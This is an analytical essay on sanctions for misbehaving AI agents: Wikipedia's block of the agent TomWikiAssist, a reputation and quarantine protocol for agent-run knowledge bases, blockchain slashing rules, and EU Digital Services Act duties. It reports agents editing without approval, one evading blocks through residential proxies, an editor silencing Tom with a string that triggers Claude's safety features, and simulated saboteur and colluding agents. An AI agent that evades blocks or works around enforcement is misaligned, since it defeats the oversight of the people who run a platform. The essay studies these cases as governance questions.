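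Tom had broken two rules. An administrator blocked it for running as an unapproved bot, according to the agent's own blog post. The Wikipedian stresses another rule, which prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. Approval would have fixed only the first violation, so Tom could perhaps have returned to do some other task, but not the one its operator had in mind.

TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, called the block fair and described its own activity as editing at scale. The Wikipedian reports instead that the agent kept to a human pace and volume, in which case it would never have exceeded Wikipedia's speed limit for bots.

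As an unofficial remedy, one editor also posted a string of characters known to trigger safety features in Claude. The agent went quiet. A few days after the block, the administrator asked about the agent's purpose. It answered at length on its talk page and named its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in public code records that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts. The block kept working because Wikipedia's servers enforce it regardless of the agent's software.

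The agent then drafted a complaint against the editor. It objected to being called a "clanker", described the string as harassment, and treated questions about its operator's identity as a personal attack. An administrator responded by removing its access to the talk page. The agent continued on its blog and on Moltbook.

Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, blocked users lose talk-page access only for continued abuse or serious threats, and it's debatable whether one complaint qualifies. A blocked person may also object to how others behaved. But an agent can produce long complaints for a few cents, while volunteers answer them in their free time. A limit of one short message a day would have let the agent keep communicating without taking much of the volunteers' time, although the software's standard block settings don't include this option. The operator could also respond from their own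 account, which a block on the bot should not affect.

The operator was largely absent from the discussion. Wikipedia expects operators to answer questions about their bots promptly, without using the bot's account, but Tom answered for itself. It said its operator had set a general direction but had not chosen the articles or reviewed the edits before they appeared. Gizmodo, citing 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, identified the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction".

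### The rule that followed

Later in March, Wikipedia's editors replaced the rule on new articles with a broader guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and they overwhelmingly supported the change (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). The guideline allows two exceptions, basic copyedits to an editor's own writing and translation (Boing Boing, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). Copyedits require human review and translators must know both languages (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so an unsupervised agent can't rely on either exception.

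Tom was only part of the reason for the new rule. Editors had been discussing how to protect the site from AI agents since mid-February, and many already saw the old rule as a placeholder. The new rule applies to people as well as agents. It specifies no penalties, but repeated misuse can count as disruptive editing, which may lead to a temporary suspension and eventually a permanent ban, with a right of appeal.

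The editors gave several reasons for restricting AI, and these support different remedies. According to the guideline, AI-generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, emphasised volume. Adair quotes Lebleu as saying, "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day." Barkeep49, another editor, said it was important to Wikipedians that people write the content.

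A rate limit can reduce the work an agent creates for volunteers. Suppose a volunteer needs half an hour to check the sources of a new article. An agent that writes ten articles a day then takes up five hours of volunteer time a day, and a limit of one article a week cuts that to half an hour a week. But 100 such agents, all within the limit, would still take up 50 hours a week. A rate limit also doesn't make the text more accurate or satisfy people who want an encyclopedia written by humans. Only excluding AI text, however good it becomes, would satisfy them.

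Editors also disagreed about whether they needed new rules for agents. Some thought the existing rule on bot-like editing was enough, since it applies to disruptive mass editing by people or programs. Others replied that an agent can do harm while editing at an ordinary pace. One argued that it makes no practical difference whether an account is an agent or a person pretending to be one.

Tom had said what it was when challenged, but Wikipedia can't rely much on agents doing so. According to The Wikipedian, editors reported a second account, HermeneuticMind, on 19 March for making AI-generated edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Administrators blocked it too.

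Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing traces of a chatbot. The warning may help someone who doesn't know the rule, but an agent that sends its edits directly to the server never opens that editor. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that agents could alert editors to niche news but that Wikipedia would not let them edit directly, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*.

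### Whether the block was proportionate

One argument for the block comes from Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), who want websites to admit far more agents. Their paper, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, proposes that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to do so through an agent. The agent would have to identify itself, and the platform would have to disclose how it treats agents. The platform could restrict an agent only in proportion to a concrete risk, and would need evidence of that risk, such as past incidents or safety tests.

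Pattison and colleagues borrow a three-part test from constitutional law. A restriction must advance its aim, no milder measure can achieve that aim, and the costs must not outweigh the benefits. Server load, fraud and third parties' privacy can justify a restriction, but shielding a company from competition or speculating about what agents might do can't. They also accept that some spaces exist for people and may need to keep agents out, though they want this to remain exceptional.

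They find Wikipedia's response to Tom fully compatible with these principles. One agent like Tom might do little harm, they write, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages. They oppose indiscriminate exclusion, but don't claim that an agent may take part however it likes.

The block clearly passes the first part of the test, since it stopped the edits. The second part is harder to judge, because a partial block covering all articles would also have stopped them while letting Tom suggest changes on the articles' discussion pages. But volunteers would still have had to read those suggestions, so the milder measure would have saved them less work. The third part favours the block, because Jacobs could still edit Wikipedia himself and readers lost little.

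The evidence of harm is weaker than Pattison and colleagues' wording suggests. The Wikipedian judged that Tom caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. In March 2026, the danger from hundreds of agents like Tom was a forecast, though editors could base it on years of cleaning up chatbot text that people had pasted in. The new guideline also fits the idea of delegation quite well, because Jacobs may not publish AI-generated articles under his own name either, so his agent loses no right that he has.

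The block and the guideline are more selective than the banks' and shops' exclusion of outside agents. The guideline excludes a kind of contribution rather than every automated account, and Wikipedia still approves bots for suitable tasks, so an agent can still apply to fix formatting.

### A knowledge base with agents as editors

Wikipedia's rules assume that people review what programs do. Steven Johnson's *Deliberative Curation* proposes a knowledge base where agents both write and review the entries. An entry normally goes live if no reviewer objects within a few hours. If a reviewer objects, the agents can discuss the entry and then vote.

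Votes count according to reputation. Each agent has two running totals, α for good outcomes, such as an accepted entry or a vote that matches the final decision, and β for bad ones. Both start at 1, and the agent's own record gives it a reputation of

*r* = α / (α + β).

A new agent therefore starts at 0.5, and one with eight good outcomes and two bad ones has 9/12, or 0.75. An agent's voting weight combines this figure with a measure of how much other trusted agents trust it. Newcomers have a fixed minimum weight and can't review entries at first.

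For violations, the protocol adds graduated sanctions in Ostrom's style, which escalate from a warning to a rate limit, a loss of privileges, and finally a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count far more than poor content. Many agents wouldn't remember a penalty, so the server enforces it, and both the agent and its operator can look up the agent's current status. At the higher steps, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and fix it.

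Broken agents go into quarantine instead. A quarantined agent can still take part, but its votes carry less weight and its entries go into a low-priority review queue. The quarantine doesn't count as an offence. If nobody repairs the agent before a deadline, it moves to the ordinary ladder, so an absent operator can't leave it in quarantine forever.

Suppose three reviewers, each with a weight of 0.4, approve an entry, and a faulty agent with a weight of 0.7 votes against it for no reason. The total is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, short of the 0.6 that Johnson's simulation requires for acceptance. If quarantine cuts the faulty agent's weight to 0.1, the total is 1.1 and the entry passes. A block like Wikipedia's would remove the bad vote entirely, but it would leave no new evidence of whether the agent had recovered.

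If entries go live when nobody objects, the low-priority queue could make a broken agent's work easier to publish, because fewer reviewers look there. The protocol doesn't specify whether quarantined agents lose this fast route. They should lose it, or their entries should wait until at least one reviewer approves them.

### Random errors and consistent bias

The protocol has to distinguish broken agents from malicious ones, and Johnson proposes doing this by the pattern of their errors. An agent whose errors are random, so that it approves good and bad entries equally often, is probably broken, while one that regularly approves bad entries and rejects good ones appears to be pursuing a goal, which suggests malice.

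Johnson leaves a formal version of the test for later work. The next table applies the basic idea to five invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Good entries approved | Bad entries approved | Likely verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 95% | 5% | Healthy | Yes |
| Agent with a random fault | 50% | 50% | Broken | Yes |
| Saboteur | 10% | 90% | Malicious | Yes |
| Agent that reads the voting scale backwards | 5% | 95% | Malicious | No |
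| Saboteur that adds random votes | 35% | 65% | Broken, if the record is short | No |

The fourth reviewer could easily exist. In this protocol, +1 means approve and −1 means reject, but an operator might adapt an agent from a fact-checking service where +1 means "problem found". The agent would judge entries very well but reverse every vote. Because its errors would be as consistent as a saboteur's, the test would move it up the ladder towards a ban, even though changing one line of code would fix it.

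The protocol already collects information that could reveal this bug, because each vote must include a reason from a fixed list, such as "well-sourced" or "inaccurate". The faulty agent would reject entries as well-sourced and approve them as inaccurate, whereas a competent saboteur would choose reasons that match its votes. Administrators could also check whether the errors began right after a software update, or give the agent a few test entries and ask its operator to explain the results.

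Bugs that affect several agents are harder to recognise. If 20 agents run on the same language model and the model wrongly rates a certain journal as unreliable, all 20 will reject entries that cite that journal. This looks like coordination, one of the most heavily weighted offences, even though the agents' operators may never have heard of one another.

An honest agent can also look biased because it disagrees with the others. Outside a simulation, nobody has a list of the good entries, so the system has to rely largely on the group's decisions. If most reviewers believe a fabricated source and one agent keeps rejecting entries that cite it, that agent's record will look like sabotage. Some blockchains avoid this problem for certain offences by using cryptographic proof, but no such proof exists for a bad judgment about an encyclopedia entry.

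The opposite mistake, treating a saboteur as broken, does less immediate harm because quarantine still reduces the agent's influence. But it weakens deterrence, because no offence is recorded and the agent can return to full standing after an apparent repair. An operator can also start a quarantine by reporting a fault, which is useful when the report is honest but gives dishonest operators an excuse when they are caught. Johnson limits how long a quarantine lasts but not how many an agent may have. Counting repeated quarantines as weak evidence of malice would make the system harder to exploit, but would somewhat disadvantage honest operators with unreliable software.

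### A simulation without sanctions

Johnson tested the protocol with 100 scripted, simulated agents. In the milder of two scenarios, 40% were honest, 10% broken and 10% malicious, while the rest were lazy, strategic or sycophantic, or built up trust before exploiting it. In the harsher one, only 25% were honest. Johnson ran each scenario 30 times, with 500 rounds per run.

No agent received a sanction, so the simulation provides no evidence about whether the ladder's warnings, rate limits, suspensions or bans work. Johnson suggests the thresholds may have been too lenient.

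The set-up makes this very plausible. The agents proposed two entries a round in total, with five reviewers for each, and the ladder counted violations over 50 rounds. In that time, an average agent submitted one entry and cast only five votes, which is hardly enough to show a pattern of offences. Even over a whole run, it cast only about 50 votes, roughly 25 on good entries and ten on bad ones. With so few votes, a purely random voter's approval rates for good and bad entries can easily differ by 30 percentage points, as much as those of the partly random saboteur in the table.

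The results include a false positive rate for sanctions of 3.3% among honest and broken agents in the milder scenario and 6.8% in the harsher one. These figures conflict with the statement that no sanction ever occurred. They are also identical when the sanctions are switched off, so they can't be the ladder's error rate. Johnson didn't compare runs with and without quarantine, so its benefit is also unknown.

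The simulation also tested a milder restriction, which gave less weight to agents with poor records but didn't remove them. In the first scenario, this raised the share of accepted entries that were good from 79.4% to 82.6%. It helped more in the second scenario, which had more bad agents, raising the share from 73.8% to 80.7%.

It can also discard useful opinions. Johnson replayed 1,670 decisions from Community Notes, a programme on the social network X in which users rate notes that add context to posts. For notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the programme's decision 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a simple majority. For notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched only 95.0%, compared with 98.2% for the majority. With that many raters, a few bad ones hardly affect the result, so discounting anyone's vote helps less.

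## Blockchain validators: a short jail for downtime, permanent removal for double signing

Johnson's protocol can only infer from an agent's votes whether the agent is broken or malicious. On some blockchains, an agent's own signatures can prove certain offences, and the penalties for these are far more severe than for faults that may have an innocent cause.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers store in identical copies and extend one block at a time. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, programs called validators propose new blocks and vote on them. Each validator signs its votes with a secret key, so other computers can check who sent a vote but can't forge one. The validator's operator puts down a deposit, called a stake, in the network's own currency.

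The Cosmos Hub admits the 180 validators with the most stake and weights their votes by stake, according to Cosmos' *Validator FAQ*. Other holders of the network's currency, ATOM, can add to a validator's stake. These holders, called delegators, share the validator's earnings and penalties. Anyone who withdraws stake must wait three weeks for it, and the network can still take part of it during that time for earlier offences.

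### Jail and tombstone

The Hub's penalties come from the slashing module of the Cosmos SDK, a software kit for building blockchains. Slashing a validator means destroying part of its stake. Cosmos' *x/slashing* describes two offences, downtime and double signing.

For downtime, the module records whether a validator signed each block in a recent window. If the validator missed too many, the module slashes a small part of its stake and "jails" it, removing it from the active group so that it can't vote or earn rewards. After a minimum time, the operator can request to "unjail" it. If its stake is still large enough for a place, the validator rejoins the active group, along with the delegators who stayed with it.

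A validator double-signs when it signs two different blocks for the same position in the chain. The module then destroys a larger share of the stake and "tombstones" the validator, rejecting every later request to return.

Each network sets its own values. The table compares the example values in the module's documentation with those of two live networks, the Hub and Cronos, whose values come from Cronos' *module slashing*. The Hub's ten-minute jail comes from an explorers.guru listing from an older version of the Hub's software.

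| Setting | Example values | Cosmos Hub | Cronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 100 blocks | 10,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
| Missed blocks that lead to jail | Over 50% | Over 95% | Over 50% |
| Minimum time in jail | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| Stake lost for downtime | 1% | 0.01% | None |
| Stake lost for double signing | 5% | 5% | None |

Suppose a validator on the Hub has a stake of 100,000 ATOM, of which 10,000 belong to the operator and the rest to delegators. About 19 hours after its server crashes, it has missed more than 9,500 blocks, so the Hub destroys 10 ATOM of the stake and jails the validator. The validator can return ten minutes after being jailed if the operator has repaired the server by then. Under the example values, it would be jailed after about six minutes offline and lose 1,000 ATOM.

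Now suppose the operator accidentally starts a second copy of the validator, and the two copies sign different blocks for the same position. The Hub destroys 5,000 ATOM, 500 times the loss for downtime, and the validator can never return. Only 500 of those ATOM belong to the operator. The other 4,500 belong to delegators, who have good reason to move to a more careful operator.

The operator can create a new validator with new keys but, in Cosmos's words, has to "re-earn" the delegations. In *Can I unjail validator who jailed by doublesign?*, a forum user whose validator was jailed until 31 December 9999 was also advised to start again. Tombstoning therefore excludes an identity rather than its operator, though the operator loses stake and customers.

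Permanent removal also comes with a cap, so the Hub charges a validator only once, however many conflicting blocks it signed. Evidence of double signing can take weeks to surface, and a badly configured validator may sign many such blocks in the meantime. Without the cap, a 5% charge for each would destroy 64% of its stake after 20 blocks. An earlier design let validators return after two days, and the software might have had to track 11 overlapping periods to work out which offences it had already punished. Permanent removal made this tracking unnecessary.

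### A jail that does not require a repair

The unjail request contains no evidence that the operator has fixed anything. The module checks that the minimum jail time has passed, that the operator still has some stake in the validator, and that the validator isn't tombstoned. When the module jails a validator, it clears the record of missed blocks so that the validator isn't jailed again for the same misses right after its release. The traders frozen in SWARM may have lacked this protection.

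A returning validator can't be jailed again until a full new window has passed, which takes about 20 hours on the Hub. An operator could therefore leave a broken server offline all year and keep sending requests to return. The penalties would add up to about 4.3% of the stake, which is less than the penalty for one double signing.

The Hub can be lenient about downtime because the other validators can carry on without one that is absent. A block needs votes from more than two thirds of the total voting power. If validators with 30% of the power are offline, the remaining 70% is barely enough, and the chain stops if another 5% drop out. Jailing the first group removes its votes from the total, so after the same 5% loss the remaining validators would hold 65 of 70, well above two thirds. Jailing therefore contains the harm even if no operator responds to it, although the Hub takes most of a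 day to jail an offline validator.

Operators also get a warning before they are jailed. The module publishes a notice of each missed block with the running total, and after a penalty it publishes the reason and the amount destroyed. An operator who watches these notices has 19 hours to repair a crashed server before being slashed. Google's Antigravity customers, by contrast, often had to work out for themselves why they had been suspended.

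### What the signatures prove

A validator's vote can be missing for many reasons. Its server may have crashed, its internet connection may have failed, or the validator that assembled the next block may have left the vote out. The network can count missing votes, but the count doesn't show whether anyone caused them deliberately.

Two conflicting signatures are much stronger evidence of misbehavior than silence. Anyone with the validator's public key can confirm that the matching secret key signed both messages, without trusting the person who found them, so the network can impose the penalty automatically. Double signing is also more dangerous than silence because it can help create two versions of the transaction history, letting someone spend the same money twice.

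The signatures still don't prove malice, or even that the operator controlled the key. A thief with a stolen key can produce them, and so can an honest operator with a careless backup. Operators keep backups to avoid being jailed for downtime. If the main server is only cut off from the monitoring system, the operator may think it has failed and start the spare. Both servers may then sign, which gets the validator permanently removed.

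The Hub's first slashing came in 2019. Lutsch (2019), in *A Comprehensive Guide to the Chorus Validator Infrastructure*, reports that a misconfigured validator double-signed and lost 5% of its stake, without any attack or stolen key. It was the only such case in the Hub's first nine months, with 100 validators running, according to a reply to Dubya in *Cosmos Validator Slashing History*.

A larger accident happened on Ethereum on 10 September 2025, when the network slashed 39 validators run by the company Ankr. Ankr ran them through SSV, a system that spreads each validator's work across several operators, but during maintenance it mistakenly started a parallel copy outside SSV. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) records that its staff detected the slashings at 13:17 and contacted Ankr at 13:38, and that Ankr shut down the affected operators by 13:45. The fast response couldn't reverse the slashings.

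In a few cases, the operator may have made no mistake at the time of signing. The forum user with the tombstoned validator had restored an entire chain from a backup after a failed update. The validator had presumably signed blocks before the restoration and then different ones in the same positions afterwards. Another forum discussion, *Cryptographic equivocation slashing design*, considers an operator who used the same key on a test network and on the real one. If both networks had the same identifier, someone could later present blocks from both as proof of double signing. On a standalone chain, such evidence expires after about 80 days by default.

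### When people decide about an accident

In 2023, Cosmos had to vote on whether to punish an accidental double signing. *818 Post Mortem* (Tremback, 2023) describes how Neutron, a smaller chain secured by the Cosmos Hub's validators, stopped during an upgrade on 1 August. In the rush to restart it, two validators deleted a file that protects against double signing. Together they had about 0.2% of the voting power, while an attack would have needed at least 33%. Tremback had no doubt that both had double signed by accident.

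The penalty would have been automatic on the Hub itself, but for Neutron it still required a public vote, because the Hub's developers feared that a faulty or malicious smaller chain might otherwise slash innocent validators. A community member noticed the double signing more than a week later and proposed a slash. Some voters wanted to forgive an obvious accident while the system was new. Others insisted that "code is law" whatever the intention, according to Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing*.

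Then Tremback's team found that the proposal contained the wrong block number and would have no effect even if it passed. A corrected proposal would have come too late to be fair, because delegators who had withdrawn since the offence would have escaped the penalty and those who remained would have paid more.

Tremback's remedy was to replace the vote with automatic verification, which was almost ready. That solves delay and typing errors, but it also removes the chance to forgive. Tremback also regretted that nobody had agreed beforehand how to treat accidents. A platform could avoid the same dispute by deciding this in advance, for example by setting a smaller penalty for a first offence that did no damage.

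### How Ethereum treats absence

Ethereum lowers the penalty for accidents by scaling it with the number of validators that offend at around the same time. Its current slashing rules, specified in Ethereum's *Electra*, took effect with the Pectra upgrade in May 2025. As of late November 2026, the next major upgrade had no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

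Ethereum takes a little of an absent validator's stake for each missed vote instead of jailing it. The losses stop as soon as the validator votes again, without it having to ask. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts the penalties for 36 days of missed votes at about 0.05 ETH. For a validator with 32 ETH, the minimum needed to start, that is about 0.16% of its stake. At this rate, the validator would take over 30 years to fall to 16 ETH, the balance at which Ethereum forces a validator out.

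The penalties rise sharply in an emergency called an inactivity leak. Ethereum needs votes from two thirds of the stake to make blocks final. Suppose validators holding 40 of every 100 staked coins go offline. The remaining 60 aren't enough, so the network gradually drains the absent validators' stake. Once their 40 coins have fallen to 30, the active validators hold 60 out of 90, which is the required two thirds. This throttles the absent validators by reducing their influence, but they keep their places and can resume voting at any time.

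### A penalty that grows with the number of offenders

Ethereum slashes a validator for signing two different blocks for the same position or casting certain contradictory votes. The validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its stake, or about 0.0078 ETH out of 32, and the network forces it to leave. Its remaining stake stays locked for about 36 days, during which it also pays the penalties for absence.

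Halfway through this period comes the correlation penalty. Let *B* be the validator's stake, *T* the total active stake on Ethereum, and *S* the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after this one. The penalty is

min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*).

A validator therefore loses a share of its stake equal to three times the slashed validators' share of all stake, up to its entire stake. The lock gives the network time to measure *S* before it calculates the penalty.

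| Share of all stake slashed together | Correlation penalty | Loss on 32 ETH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.01 ETH |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 ETH |
| 5% | 15% | 4.8 ETH |
| 20% | 60% | 19.2 ETH |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 ETH |

The multiplier is three because finalising two conflicting versions of history requires at least a third of the stake to sign contradictory votes. Each version needs votes from two thirds of the stake, and two groups of that size must overlap by at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Under the formula, the validators in that overlap lose their entire stake. A validator that double-signs alone can't rewrite the record, so a small penalty is enough.

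Double signing by many validators at about the same time is also evidence of intent, because attackers have to act together and independent accidents rarely cluster. But accidents can share a cause. If 40% of the stake ran on the same validator software and a bug made it double-sign, all of those validators could lose their whole deposits although nobody had planned an attack. The rule makes such a failure less likely by giving operators a reason to choose different software and hosting from everyone else, but losing the whole deposit is still very harsh for an operator who merely picked the most popular program.

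The 2025 changes greatly reduced the penalty for an isolated mistake. Before, a validator with 32 ETH lost 1 ETH immediately. It usually paid no correlation penalty, because the code rounded that penalty down to a whole number of ETH, which was zero until about 1% of all stake had been slashed. The new code also counts fractions of an ETH, but an isolated offender now loses less than 0.06 ETH in total. If Ankr's validators had 32 ETH each and Ethereum had about 36 million ETH staked, the accident would have cost about 2.4 ETH, or 0.2% of their combined stake, compared with 39 ETH for the old initial penalty alone.

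| Situation | Stake lost on the Cosmos Hub | Stake lost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Offline for 36 days | 0.01%, then jail | About 0.16% |
| One validator double-signs alone | 5% | About 0.2% |
| Validators with 5% of all stake double-sign together | 5% | About 15% |
| Validators with a third of all stake double-sign together | 5% | 100% |

The Hub's flat penalty is about 25 times as severe as Ethereum's for a lone accident, but only a twentieth as severe for an attack by validators holding a third of the stake. Ethereum's rule fits the difference in harm much better. The record also suggests that treating accidents proportionately matters. In eth2book's *Part 2*, Benjamin Edgington writes that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing on Ethereum except one came from an operator running the same keys in two places. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks between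 their builders and validators. Almost everyone who has been slashed therefore seems to have made a mistake, though attacks may be scarce because the threat of losing everything works.

On Ethereum, a slashed validator can't return, however small its offence. Its operator can deposit the remaining money under a new validator after the lock ends, but may have to queue. When the wallet company MetaMask voluntarily withdrew about 17,000 validators after a security incident in autumn 2026, the staking provider Lido expected leaving, withdrawing and re-entering to take up to 45 days, according to Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen*.

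### Platforms without proof

Few offences on ordinary platforms leave evidence as good as two conflicting signatures. A seller's agent would leave such evidence if it signed exclusive contracts for the same item with two buyers. Moltbook's server can also detect with certainty when an account has exceeded its comment limit, but a server that can count excess comments can usually refuse them, which makes a penalty unnecessary. Blockchains can't prevent double signing this way, because a validator can show one signature to some computers and the other to the rest.

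Identifying spam, misleading advertisements and bad edits requires judgment, and reports of them can be false, as many were in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. Ethereum can safely pay for reports of double signing because the network checks the signatures and rejects invented accusations. The validator that includes the evidence in a block receives 1/4096 of the offender's stake. A platform that paid for reports of misleading posts could expect many weak reports.

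Such a platform also cannot copy the ten-minute jail for its less certain cases. That jail is short partly because an absent validator does little damage. An agent suspected of fraud may do serious harm in its first minute back, even if the evidence against it is weak. The platform may need to restrict the agent until someone has examined the case, then lift the restriction quickly if the suspicion was wrong.

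A deposit could help deter operators who can cheaply replace a removed identity. In the earlier example, only a loss of at least 80 deterred the operator, and an entry fee that high would keep out some hobbyists. With a refundable deposit of 80, an honest operator gives up only the interest, about 4 a year at 5%. The platform would also need to delay withdrawals, as the Hub does for three weeks, because an operator who could withdraw the money immediately would do so before the platform discovered the violation.

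Deposits can also limit the combined influence of an operator's many identities. An operator who splits 100,000 ATOM among 100 validators gets no extra votes, because the Hub weights votes by stake. A platform could tie an operator's total posting allowance to the total deposit, instead of giving each account its own allowance as Moltbook does. Wealthy operators could then buy more influence, which may be acceptable for access to a paid service but is harder to defend in a public discussion.

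If a platform wrongly confiscated 1% of honest deposits each month, an operator with 80 at stake would expect to lose about 9 over a year, more than twice the lost interest. A platform that kept the money would also have a motive to find violations. The Hub and Ethereum avoid this by destroying what they take, except for a small reward that Ethereum pays for evidence. A platform could similarly give confiscated deposits to the victims or to an unrelated charity.

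The correlation penalty is the hardest part to transfer to other platforms. Ethereum proves each violation separately before using the number of offenders to set the size of the loss, whereas Johnson's protocol treats coordination itself as an offence. A platform that sees a thousand accounts post the same link has good reason to slow them all at once, because the combined harm could be large. But it would need more than their similar behaviour to ban them, such as evidence about each account or about a common operator.

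## European law on disclosed and time-limited restrictions

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to disclose most restrictions to the people whose accounts are affected, whether the platform throttles or excludes them. For one kind of serious abuse, it prescribes a temporary suspension. It does not direct platforms to prefer throttling to exclusion.

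### The duty to give reasons

Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information that users supply and include social networks, forums and marketplaces. They must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they restrict a user because something the user posted is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The duty applies to removing or demoting a post, withholding payments, suspending all or part of the service, and closing an account. A platform must therefore explain a throttle that makes posts harder to find, just as it must explain a ban.

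In the statement, the service must say what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts. It must also give the facts behind the decision, the law or term it relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. A sanction with such a statement would be honest in the sense used earlier.

A rate limit that applies to everyone needs no statement of reasons under Article 17, because it doesn't respond to anything a particular user posted. It is less clear whether a lower limit imposed as a penalty needs one. If an account that could post 48 times a day may now post only five times, the platform has arguably suspended part of the service, but Article 17 doesn't mention posting rates. A blocked crawler probably falls outside the article, since it has posted nothing. Its operator would then have no right under the article to learn that a site has been serving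 the crawler decoy pages.

A service does not have to give a statement of reasons if it has no electronic contact details for the user, if it is carrying out an official order against illegal content, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, link this last exception to intentional manipulation, such as the use of bots or fake accounts.

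Many misbehaving agents would not meet all three conditions of the commercial exception. A bot that floods a forum with invented political news is not commercial, and one stuck in a loop that keeps posting the same harmless comment is not deceptive. The platform should give both operators reasons for a restriction, but it does not have to give reasons to the operator of a bot that posts thousands of fake product reviews for money.

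How much work this leaves for a platform depends on how widely it can apply the exception. *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion from the University of Amsterdam, adds up X's figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X took about 4.53 million measures under its terms of service, and 97% of them were automated actions against spam and platform manipulation. All its other measures, including those based on law, came to about 650 a day, and software could easily give reasons for that many. But not all spam is both deceptive and commercial, so X may also owe reasons for part of the 97%.

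### Complaints and timed suspensions

Articles 20 and 23 apply to online platforms, the hosting services that spread users' information to the public, but exempt most small companies. Under Article 20, a user can complain free of charge for at least six months after learning of a decision, which gives even an operator who rarely checks on an agent time to complain. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, and it may not use software alone to decide complaints.

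Article 23 deals with users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content that a layperson can recognise as illegal without analysis. The platform must first warn them and then suspend them "for a reasonable period of time". The Act lists four factors to weigh:

- the number of illegal items in a given period
- their share of everything the user posted
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
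- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

The first two factors, the number of illegal items and their share of all posts, can conflict when an agent posts a lot. An agent that makes 400 posts a day, 0.5% of them manifestly illegal because of a fault, publishes 14 illegal items a week. A person who makes ten posts a week, five of them illegal, publishes fewer illegal items but a far higher proportion. Intention then helps to distinguish the faulty agent from the malicious user, although the platform may have little evidence of it.

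The Act does not define a reasonable period, but platforms must explain in their terms how they decide how long a suspension lasts. They may take stricter measures than Article 23 requires, particularly for content linked to serious crimes, so permanent bans remain possible. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately.

The same article covers people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports or complaints. After a warning, the platform must stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, one mechanism removed false reporters and another discounted their later reports. The Act's approach is closer to the second, because a false reporter loses the use of the reporting system but can keep posting.

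### Whom to notify when an agent runs the account

Article 3 of the Act defines a recipient of a service as a natural or legal person who uses it. An agent is neither, so the platform owes the statement to the person or company using the service through the agent, usually the operator. An operator who leaves no contact details has no right to a statement, which gives honest operators a reason to provide them.

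A notice sent to a mailbox that only the agent reads will reach the operator only if the agent passes it on. In Munirathinam's 100 trials with a warning notice, no agent did. The Act requires a statement that lets the recipient use the available remedies, but doesn't specify how to contact a person whose software handles their mail. A platform could ask for a separate operator address at registration, much as Wikipedia requires bot operators to identify themselves.

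When someone uses a company's assistant through a personal account, the platform would notify the account holder, who can appeal but can't repair the assistant's code. The company, which can repair it, will learn of the problem only if the account holder or the platform forwards the notice.

### Mekić's hidden account

The best-known court case about an undisclosed restriction concerned a person, Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X (Leerssen 2024, *The DSA's first shadow banning case*). On 11 October 2023, he posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. The post included the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's automated filter mistakenly flagged it as possible abuse.

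X stopped suggesting his account to people who typed its name, left his posts out of search results, and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. It didn't tell him, and other users noticed two days later that they couldn't find him.

Mekić wrote to X several times and received an automatic reply. On 12 January 2024, three months after the post, X's lawyer wrote that the post had triggered a temporary restriction but had broken no rule, and that X had lifted the restriction. X had lifted it in October, so Mekić waited far longer for an explanation than the restriction lasted. He claimed a refund of $1.87, or about six days of his $9.68 monthly subscription.

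Mekić sued X under the EU's small-claims procedure and represented himself. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 5 July. X argued that the main functions of his account had kept working and that its terms allowed it to restrict the service at any time. The judge found that the missing functions were part of what Mekić could expect under the contract, and that the term X relied on was unfair to consumers because it let the company change or stop the service at its sole discretion.

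X also argued that Article 17 covers restrictions on specific posts, whereas it had restricted a whole account. The judge rejected this distinction because hiding an account also hides its posts. That reasoning matters for agents because platforms often restrict an agent's account rather than its individual posts. Finally, X objected that the number of posts on its platform made individual explanations disproportionate. The judge replied that X had not substantiated this and that, under the Act, large platforms should be more transparent.

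The Court of Amsterdam concluded that X had breached Article 17 but refused to declare this formally, because Mekić now knew the reasons for the restriction and had claimed no harm from the breach. The judge did declare a breach of contract, awarded Mekić the $1.87 and €162.43 in costs, and ordered X to give him an effective point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

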